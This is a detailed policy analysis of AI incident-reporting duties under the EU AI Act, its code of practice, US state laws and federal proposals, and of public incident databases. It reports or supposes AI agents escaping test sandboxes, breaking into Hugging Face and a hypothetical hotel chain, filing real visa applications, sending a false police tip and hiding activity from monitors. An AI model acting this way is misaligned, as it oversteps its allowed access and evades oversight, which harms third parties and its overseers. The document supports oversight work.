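The EU AI Act requires a developer to report a serious incident as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or probably did. Even if it hasn't yet established this, it must report most serious incidents within 15 days of becoming aware of them, or within 10 days if someone has died. The limit is two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, or if there is a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states.

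It is less clear when the period starts. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that an AI system has led to, so a developer that hears of a death but has not yet connected it with its own product could argue that it is not "aware" of a serious incident. American crash reporting avoids this argument because its five days begin when a company hears of the crash from any source. The AI Act lets a developer send an incomplete first report and complete it later, but sets no deadline for the complete version.

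Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the developer, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the developer, it takes over the duty to report. This transfer of duty probably explains why the deadline in Article 73 runs from when the developer "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. If the developer's deadline always ran from when the deployer became aware, a developer whose customer waited two weeks to tell it would have one day left to report.

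The report goes to the authority in the country where the incident occurred. If that country can't be determined, the report goes to the authority where the deployer has its place of business, under the Commission's draft guidance as described by the law firm Freshfields. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must inform the Commission immediately. The developer must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before investigating in any way that alters the system and could hinder a later search for the cause.

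Article 73 requires less reporting where another EU law already requires an equivalent report. A bank that built its own credit-scoring system would report a serious technical failure under the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance. A&O Shearman explains that the bank would need to file an additional report under the AI Act only for a breach of fundamental rights, such as systematic discrimination against certain applicants.

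The same applies to medical devices. If the hospital chatbot counted as a device, as software that recommends doses often does, a child's death would be reported to regulators under medical device law. That law also covers malfunctions that might have led to a death, so the wrong dose that the nurse caught could be reportable under it, although the AI Act does not cover it.

### The postponement and the unfinished guidance

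In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act with a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus. The regulation postponed the main rules on high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement covers three sections of the Act, none of which includes Article 73. The law firm Steptoe notes that duties the amendment does not address keep their existing dates. Article 73 has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026.

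Article 73 probably requires no reports in practice before December 2027. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have been postponed. Article 26, which includes the deployer's duty to pass on news of an incident, has been postponed too. A regulator could argue that Article 73 already applies because the Omnibus does not mention it, but it would first have to explain how a system can be high-risk before the classification rules are in force.

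Even then, many systems will be exempt, because the Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the new date. According to the Omnibus, the exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, as long as the developer lawfully sold at least one before the deadline. A company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it for years without having to report a serious incident. Frequent updates may end the exemption sooner for AI than for other products, but the company will have a reason to call every update minor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

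The Omnibus will also send some reports to the AI Office instead of a national authority. This applies when one company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the general-purpose model beneath it, and when the AI is built into a very large online platform or search engine. OpenAI would report to the AI Office about a hiring tool built on its own model, but the recruitment firm would still report to the national regulator because its tool uses somebody else's model. There are exceptions for areas including regulated products, critical infrastructure, policing and finance.

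The deadlines stay the same. The AI Office must pass the information to the authority in the country where the developer or its legal representative is based, which may not be where the harm occurred. If a tool from a company with an Irish representative discriminated against applicants in Poland, the Irish authority, not the Polish one, would automatically receive the details.

Companies preparing for these rules have only draft guidance to work from. The Act required the Commission to publish guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission missed that date, issued a draft with a reporting template on 26 September and took comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. But on 30 May 2026 the European Commission's page for *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) still offered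 only the draft, and no final version seems to have appeared since. The delay matters less now that the first reports are probably a year away. The draft would not help developers of frontier models, because it covers only Article 73 (European Commission, 2025).

### The most capable models

Article 55 requires developers to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay", as quoted by act legal. They must report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act does not specify a number of days, so developers turn to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models.

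According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on risks from AI, developers that sign the code's chapter on safety and security must look for incidents in the news, research papers and incident databases. They must also give users, outsiders and the firms that build on their models a clear way to report incidents. Developers must file a first report within two to 15 days of learning that their model was involved in an incident. These time limits largely copy those in Article 73, with one important addition.

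| Type of incident | Article 73 | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement of EU law | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | Not listed | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

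The developer sends an update every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The developer must keep its records for at least five years.

Five days is slow by cybersecurity standards. NIS2 gives an affected organisation 24 hours to send an early warning. An agent that is still moving through another company's network can do a lot of harm in five days. The AI Office could argue that "without undue delay" requires a faster report in such a case, but a developer that had met the code's deadline would have a strong defence.

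Only Article 55 is binding, so a company that misses one of the code's deadlines does not break the law for that reason alone. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and as creating no presumption that a company complies with the Act, although developers may rely on an approved code to show that they do. A signatory that took three weeks to report a cyberattack would therefore find it hard to explain why the delay was not undue. A company that did not sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, would have more room to argue, though the AI Office would probably measure it against the code's five-day deadline too.

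The Commission's reporting template has a similar status. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes the form, dated 4 November 2025, as a way to demonstrate compliance with Article 55. The form's fields follow the information to be reported under the code. A company could send the same facts in a letter, but it would gain little by doing so.

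### An invented break-in, from awareness to final report

Suppose a developer has signed the code and sells its model in Europe. In February 2027 a travel agency uses the model to run an agent that books rooms. A hotel chain's website rejects one of the agent's bookings, so the agent breaks into the chain's servers and copies guests' details.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | What the code requires |
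|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 24 February | The hotel chain finds an intruder in its servers but does not know whose it is | Nothing yet, because the developer does not know |
| Wednesday 3 March | The developer confirms from its logs that the intruder was an agent running on its model | The five days begin |
| Monday 8 March | The developer sends its first report | This is the last day for it |
| Monday 5 April | The hotel chain is still replacing passwords and checking its servers | First update |
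| Monday 3 May | The developer is testing a fix | Second update |
| Friday 14 May | The fix is in place and the hotel chain's servers are secure | The 60 days begin |
| Tuesday 13 July | The developer sends its final report | This is the last day for it |

The whole process takes up to 132 days from awareness of the incident, most of it for establishing the cause. The first report is due long before anyone can explain why the agent broke in.

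The date most open to dispute is 3 March, when the developer finished checking its logs. If the travel agency had warned the developer on 26 February that its agent was probably responsible, the AI Office might say that the five days began then and ended on 3 March. A cautious company would send the first report as soon as it had a credible suspicion.

The deadline also depends on the type of incident. If the agent had broken into a power company and caused serious and irreversible disruption, the first report would have been due on 5 March. But a company may not know on the first day how serious the disruption is or whether it is reversible, so it is safest to assume the shortest deadline that could apply.

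The reporting deadline runs from when the developer notices an incident, so a developer that notices nothing cannot miss it. Even if the agent had been inside the servers since Christmas, the five days would still begin on 3 March. The promise to watch outside sources is meant to limit this problem, but the AI Office can do little to enforce that promise unless it can show that the developer did not look.

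### What OpenAI reported, and when

European Commission officials said on 31 July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the companies' summer incidents before making them public, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI's incident was the Hugging Face breach. In Anthropic's case, its models had got into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests.

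OpenAI seems to have met the code's five-day deadline for reporting the Hugging Face breach, if its briefing to the Commission counts as a first report. OpenAI has said that it learned of the intrusion only after Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July. It had already briefed the Commission when it went public on 21 July, five days after that announcement.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that a team at OpenAI saw models in testing reach the open internet in late May. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and staff decided that the test could continue. Neither event started the five-day reporting period, because the agents had not yet broken into Hugging Face. A company can therefore meet the reporting deadline even after ignoring warnings for seven weeks.

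The agents used the German wiki in the spring, and OpenAI confirmed the case on 5 September. According to TNW, OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks by then. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed that a report had arrived but would not say when OpenAI had sent it. Article 55 sets no time limit except "without undue delay", so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI reported in time. TNW also points out that the code has no obvious deadline for a model that misbehaves without causing measurable harm.

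"Incident reports are not just a tick-box," Regnier told reporters, and the Commission expects companies to be precise about the measures they plan to take. That is reasonable for a final report, but if the Commission expected the same precision in the first report, developers would have a reason to delay it until they had a plan.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duty to report under Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Before then, the Office relied on developers to cooperate voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, agreed in June to share its Mythos model after the EU had sought access for months, according to The Next Web. The Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and ask for access to them. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing an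 information request or giving misleading answers is punishable in itself, even if the developer thinks it had no duty to report.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that providers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have longer to comply with the Act, until 2 August 2027.

The AI Office has limited powers and staff. The Omnibus lets it inspect the EU premises of companies whose high-risk systems it supervises, copy their records and question their staff, but the Act gives it no such power of inspection when it investigates a general-purpose model. In a case like the Hugging Face breach, it would have to rely mainly on what the developer sent and on its own tests of the model. The unit responsible for enforcement had 36 people when the enforcement powers began, according to The Next Web. That may be enough to read incident reports from a handful of developers, but the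 unit also has to evaluate and investigate their models.

The European Commission began by asking selected developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which reported the requests on 9 September without naming the developers. On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel of independent experts to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

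Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-outs. According to Constantin's summary of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. It apparently objected to the documents, and nothing indicates that it thought the original notifications late or invalid. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, did not name the companies but said that the AI Office's requests in general covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments that they cannot break out of.

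Formal investigations may follow soon. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report from 4 December that the Commission could open them that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. It wanted more detail on the breaches, including whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU. The Commission still needed to ask this in October, more than two months after the companies' first briefings, although an early update should have included the answer if the companies were following the code's four-week schedule.

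### Whether the research exemption covers internal testing

An investigation would have to address Article 2(8), which exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Both companies' break-outs happened during tests, and Constantin cites lawyers who argue that the Act therefore does not cover them.

Küsters also reads Article 55 as applying only to models already on the market. Even if a court decided that breaking into a real company was not research, and so not exempt, OpenAI could argue that Article 55 did not cover the model mainly responsible, because it never released that model.

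The text of the Act gives the Commission some support. It applies to "providers" that place general-purpose models on the EU market (amended text reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026), and OpenAI is one of them regardless of which of its models misbehaved. The EU AI Act's *Recital 115*, one of the introductory passages that explain the Act's purpose, also calls for a report if "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident. The mention of development suggests that some incidents before a model's release could be reportable.

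The recital makes the broad reading of the exemption harder to defend than it looks from Article 2(8) alone, but it does not settle the matter. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot create a duty that its articles leave out. "Development" could also mean further work on a model already on sale, since developers keep updating models after release.

The Commission may try a different argument. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission would then not have to show that the breach was a "serious incident", because the duty to assess and reduce risks applies even if no listed harm has occurred. It would still have to deal with the exemption, since the alleged failure also happened during research. Its case would be stronger if it could show that the same weak monitoring also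 covered models OpenAI was already selling.

Küsters wants the Commission and the AI Office to clarify how developers should report incidents that occur in tests before a model's release, whether in the code of practice, in guidance on Article 55 or through a separate mechanism. He points out that the most demanding tests of a model's abilities take place before release, when the exemption is most likely to apply. Changing the code would be quickest and could cover these tests even if the Act does not, but only for companies that sign it. Guidance would cover every developer, though a court could overrule it. Amending Article 2(8) would settle the question for everyone, but the Digital Omnibus did not change that paragraph.

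## Reporting to American authorities

An American AI developer may soon have to report the same incident to four offices in three states, but no general federal law requires it to report the incident to the federal government. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws cover only "critical safety incidents", and in most cases an event qualifies only after somebody has suffered harm.

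### The three state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) was the model for the other two laws. It requires reports from frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Some other duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York has since adopted both categories, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

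| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred | 72 hours, or 24 hours in urgent cases |
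| Confidentiality | Incident reports are exempt from the public records law | Large developers can submit summaries of risks from internal use confidentially | The law creates confidential reporting channels |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for safety frameworks and audits |

The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) lists the two recipients in Illinois, and the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* gives the 24-hour deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the later start for frameworks and audits.

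New York's deadline is much shorter than California's, but the two periods start at different points. The law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that New York's 72 hours run from a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred. California's period runs from "discovering" an incident. Suppose a developer finds on 1 March that a model has been hiding its activity from the company's monitors, and its lawyers conclude on 22 March that this meets the legal definition. The New York report could then be due on 25 March. California's would be due on 16 March if "discovering" means finding the behaviour, or on 6 April if it means recognising that the behaviour qualifies.

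California's 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, so it would not cover stolen model weights until someone had been hurt. When the rule does apply, the developer must warn the police or another suitable authority, but the Office of Emergency Services might not hear of the incident until two weeks later.

New York requires the same four pieces of information as California's short form, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Neither state requires the developer to report the cause of the incident or how it was fixed. In California, a developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to, so the state could never find out why the incident happened. Under the EU's code of practice, the developer would have to submit a final report.

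In California, only the Attorney General can sue over a missed report, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so smaller ones must report but face no fine under SB 53 if they don't. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). New York's Attorney General also enforces the state's law, and IRMI, a publisher of risk and insurance guidance, notes that private citizens cannot sue under it.

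Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out. These audits could help with incident reporting, because an auditor who sees a developer's internal records might find incidents the developer never reported.

### What California does with a report

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives AI incident reports through an online portal, which members of the public can also use confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A Hugging Face engineer could have filed a report there in July. But the report has to explain why the incident qualifies, and an outsider would rarely know whether a model had deceived its developer.

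SB 53 requires the office to review reports from developers and allows it to review those from the public. The office or the Attorney General may then send a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first seriously consider trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The law does not require the office to warn other developers the way NASA warns airlines and airports, and it does not authorize the office to order a repair.

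From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual report for the legislature and the governor, with anonymised and combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. Anonymising the information will be difficult if there are only one or two incidents. Illinois will publish its first annual report on 1 January 2029, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments.

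No official or developer seems to have confirmed that California has received any reports of critical safety incidents. At the legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. She also said that when the law passed, none of the frontier companies had met its thresholds for reporting an incident. Outsiders cannot check because the reports are exempt from the public records law.

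The first annual report may give a number, but zero could mean either that no incidents qualified or that companies had not reported those that did. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* raises the question of how often models have escaped at companies that chose not to mention it, which neither state nor federal officials can answer.

### Plans to strengthen the California law

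In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) studied how California should put SB 53 into practice. They warn that early rules may be ineffective and hard to undo because AI changes so quickly, but that waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. They think SB 53 helps because companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, which the government can then check.

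Singer and colleagues find that several early choices will affect how California manages these risks for years, including which companies the rules should cover and how officials should sort information about incidents. Sorting matters because anyone can use the portal. If 500 people complain about bad chatbot advice in the week that a developer reports a runaway agent, officials need to notice the developer's report first. They also conclude that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and that the state needs better capacity to evaluate models.

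These authors know the law well but are not independent of it. Singer also co-wrote the 2025 report by Bommasani and colleagues that first proposed this approach for California. One member of the writing group now works at Cal OES and another at Anthropic.

California is considering bigger changes. Governor Newsom ordered a review in September 2026, and State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites AI agents that had tried to defeat companies' security protocols. The recommendations came on 18 November. According to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would expand incident reporting, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

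Officials with a shutdown power would need much faster reports than SB 53 provides, since an official who hears about a runaway agent 15 days later has probably missed the emergency. At least one large developer may accept tighter rules. OpenAI said in August that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards", as Chen reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026).

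### Federal law and the bills before Congress

Merken and Scarcella explained in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026) that federal law contains no general duty to report dangerous behaviour by an AI model. Older laws cover some of the consequences. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. This rule now applies to Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. But if a model broke out and cost the company little money, the incident would probably not be material.

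All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information, and federal laws add similar duties in healthcare and finance. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers about the safety of its product. None of these rules clearly applies when a developer sees alarming behaviour in a test but nobody outside the company has lost data or money.

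*House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes the AI Incident Reporting Act, a House bill from June 2026 that would create a federal reporting duty. Developers would have seven days from discovery to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce. The Commerce Department would tell congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs about the most serious incidents within 48 hours. Because the bill covers dangerous capabilities and security breaches, it could bring in reports before anyone was hurt, which SB 53 rarely does.

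The bill, sponsored by Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let the department decide which models to cover and where to set the reporting thresholds, after consulting developers and other experts. That would make the rules easier to update but could delay them. Congress also left the details of its 2022 cyber reporting law to an agency, and the reporting duty had still not taken effect more than four years later.

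Senators are considering a different approach, a "duty of care" that would require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Under one proposal, the Secretary of Commerce could ask a company for evidence of its precautions. This would be useful once an incident was known, but the Secretary would first need to know which company to ask.

Federal action could also weaken the state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that President Trump has ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", and that his policy framework calls for federal law to override state rules on AI development. If Congress did that without creating a federal reporting duty, developers would have fewer obligations than now.

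### Twenty visa applications and a federal process

Federal work on AI incidents began before the autumn and became more urgent in October. *AI Incident Management*, a May presentation by Raunak and Cihon (2026), quoted the government's AI Action Plan, which called for adding AI to existing incident-response practices.

That month Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the department's website and submitted it there. It did this in May and August. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised.

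Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. SB 53 would not have required the report, because the applications injured nobody and posed no catastrophic risk.

According to Hoefer, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, responded by demanding immediate disclosure of such incidents and quick action to repair any damage. No general federal law required this, and it is unclear from the word "immediate" when the obligation begins. In another case that Anthropic disclosed, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, but most of that time passed before Anthropic knew. Better monitoring could have shortened the delay by weeks, compared with days at most for an order to report immediately after detection.

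The task force held its first formal meeting a few days after its demand. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, was assigned to work out how developers should report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials.

The next day, 16 October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The three reporting practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. It also says organisations should set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents to them, which might have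 helped the Philadelphia police.

The agencies define a "control incident" much more broadly than California defines a critical safety incident. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these compromise either the limits its operator set on the task or the means of human oversight. Nobody outside the company has to be affected. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

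The visa applications seem to fit this definition. A rule limited to unauthorised access to outside systems might not have covered them, since anyone can open a visa form on a public website. The Hugging Face breach also fits, whether or not the agents deceived OpenAI. The earlier episode in late May, when OpenAI's models reached the open internet during a test, arguably fits too. A report at that time could have alerted the government about seven weeks before Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

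The definition's term "significant" is vague, and NIST, NSA and CISA list severity scores as future work, although an incident's severity may determine which practices apply. The agencies also exclude actions caused mainly by an attacker, for instance through prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. If an agent started emailing strangers, its operator would have to investigate whether someone had planted an instruction before classifying the event. Michael's process could avoid this problem by accepting a report before the company knows the cause. The task force is already interested in hacks and in jailbreaks, in which users get round a model's safeguards.

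A clause in SB 53 could connect the federal and state systems. It lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer could then choose to follow the federal document, but failing to meet its standards would violate California law. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become enforceable against a company that chose to follow it.

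### Open models and deployed agents

Rules for frontier developers do not cover many of the systems that could cause incidents. Matias and Zhang (2026) make this criticism of New York's law in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, and it applies to California's too. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computers, where its developer cannot see what it does. If a hospital's chatbot ran on such a model and gave a child the wrong dose, the developer might never find out. The hospital would know, but these laws would not require it to report the incident because it is not a frontier developer.

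A threshold based on computing power also leaves out what people let a model do. A weaker model with access to a company's bank account may be more dangerous than a stronger one that only answers questions. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models, running locally, could power a worm (a program that spreads from one device to another) that adapted its strategy as it spread. Matias and Zhang add that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed to operate in unconstrained environments.

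They would rather base the rules on an agent's autonomy, its tools and the setting it works in. They would also extend reporting to every organisation between the developer and the user. They want to make reports less burdensome to file because the RAISE Act gives some of those involved a reason to avoid reporting.

There is a reasonable case for starting narrow. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and acknowledged that those companies' models might one day need further legislation. When the law passed, outside analysts estimated that only a few models exceeded the computing threshold, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A handful of developers is a manageable number for an agency that has never handled AI incidents. John Bailey argues in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that compulsory transparency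 is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

The Reason Foundation supports a narrow law, but warns in *California's AI law works by staying narrow* that a fixed computing-power threshold will miss new models that match older ones with less computing power, while still covering older, inefficient models. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature does not have to adopt them.

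Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can usually tell before training whether a model will exceed the threshold. Autonomy is harder to measure, and a duty based on it could cover thousands of small businesses that use agents for routine work. It seems better to keep the compulsory duty on frontier developers for now and collect reports from deployers through the systems they already use. Hospitals could record on their medication error forms whether an AI system was involved and, if so, which model and version. That would cover the morphine case regardless of how much computing power was used to train the model. A small business often has no such form or regulator, so it would still need a voluntary channel for reporting problems with its agents.

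## Shared databases and the reporting of flaws

Anyone can submit an AI failure to two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), even if they have no regulator to report to. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects its entries automatically from news reports. All three rely mainly on press coverage, so they cover many kinds of harm but rarely show why a system failed. Cybersecurity specialists share information through a public list of software flaws and private exchanges between companies, and Singapore's framework suggests versions of both for AI.

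### How an incident gets into a database

People submit cases to the AI Incident Database through a web form, with a link to a public account of what happened. An editor decides whether there is a plausible argument that an AI system caused harm or nearly did, then adds the account to an existing incident or opens a new one with its own number. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, the database's founder, McGregor (2020), gives the example of incident 3, which brought together 18 reports on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Keeping several accounts of an incident preserves disagreements about it, in this case over how far technical or human factors were to blame.

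The OECD uses language models instead of editors to catalogue AI incidents. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 groups a day concern AI. A small model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where an AI system led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The models then classify each article separately and the majority decides, so if two of three articles describe only a possible harm, the event is a hazard. A model writes the title, summary and severity rating from three articles, and another check looks for earlier entries about the same event.

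The AIAAIC repository works more like the AI Incident Database, with public submissions and human editors. It began as a list kept by one person, Charlie Pownall.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | AIAAIC repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Submitted links, mostly to news stories | News stories from Event Registry | Submitted cases, mostly from news stories |
| Who decides what goes in | Editors | Language models | Editors |
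| Size | Incident numbers had reached 1,828 by mid-November 2026 | About 17,629 incidents and hazards in September 2026 | Hundreds of incidents in 2025 |

The OECD's total is nearly ten times as large as the AI Incident Database's, partly because it includes hazards and because the models that classify its entries accept weak evidence. One entry classed as an incident was an "unverified and anonymous" claim that Claude Fable 5 had replaced most of a company's software developers. Another entry, classed as a hazard, was the signing of a contract for AI that detects mines, although nothing had gone wrong.

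Two databases can therefore record the same event quite differently. In November 2026 the AI Incident Database added incident 1828, in which AI agents tried to exploit weaknesses in the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated staff there. The company Trajectory Labs had been running the agents in safety tests. The entry links to Epoch AI's own account, but the OECD's monitor would include the event only if a news outlet covered it. The monitor would then probably list it as a hazard, unless the article described actual harm. The monitor also stops adding articles to an event after four days, and according to its methodology, later articles are likely to become a separate entry.

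### Matching and classifying reports

Editors of the AI Incident Database must decide whether a new report describes an incident they already know about. Headlines can make this difficult. In one incident in the database, a robot punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse. One headline refers to 54 workers who needed treatment and another to 24 who went to hospital.

Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, tested whether software could help match new reports to existing incidents. Their system turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then ranks existing incidents by how close they are to the new report. They trained and tested it on 3,805 reports about 815 incidents. In the test reports, the right incident was among the top three suggestions 98.2% of the time, compared with 58.4% for a standard method based on matching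 words. When the system had only titles, this fell to 77.2%.

This would save editors a lot of searching, but the test was easier than their real job because every test report belonged to an incident already in the database. Editors also have to recognise new incidents, and a system that always suggests the closest match could encourage them to treat two similar crashes as one incident. The researchers have not yet tried the system in live editing.

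Some incidents have no clear boundaries, even to an expert. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues point out in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that it is unclear when the algorithm's part began, or when the harm ended for children who went into foster care. For recurring failures, the database has proposed "variants", entries that share a known incident's cause, kind of harm and AI system. If forty hospitals reported the same faulty dosing search, editors could list one incident and 39 variants.

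Researchers can classify an incident in the database by its cause or its harm. The Goals, Methods, and Failures scheme records what a system was for, what technology it used and why it failed, and marks each cause as "known" or "potential". A harm scheme from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology separates tangible harms, such as injury, from intangible ones, and harms that happened from those that might. The wrong morphine dose would be a search failure under the first scheme and a possible physical injury under the second. An engineer would find the first label more useful, while a health regulator setting priorities might prefer the second.

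Classifying incidents by hand is slow. When the database held more than 750 incidents, researchers had applied the harm scheme to 214 of them and the failure scheme to 188. Sidhu and colleagues found in 2026 that no scheme covered the whole database. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* describes a project that uses language models to classify the incidents. This makes full coverage practical, but a model cannot identify a technical cause that is missing from the news story.

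### What press reports can teach

McGregor hoped that engineers would learn from the database the way airlines learn from crash reports. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, conclude that this has not happened, because journalists seldom have the technical details. They mention one exception, a study that identified 24 sources of risk behind the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. That study could draw on official crash investigations, which most AI incidents never get.

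The editors have tried to fill the gap by collecting companies' own accounts. By March 2025 the database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, and editors had tagged 163 of the reports as responses. Richards and colleagues found that only five of those responses were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. The companies promised to learn and improve, but did not explain what they had learned or what they would change.

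Richards and colleagues think the database is more useful for studying who takes responsibility after a failure. They found that being identifiable did not make a company more likely to respond. The same organisation had developed and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of incidents with a tagged response.

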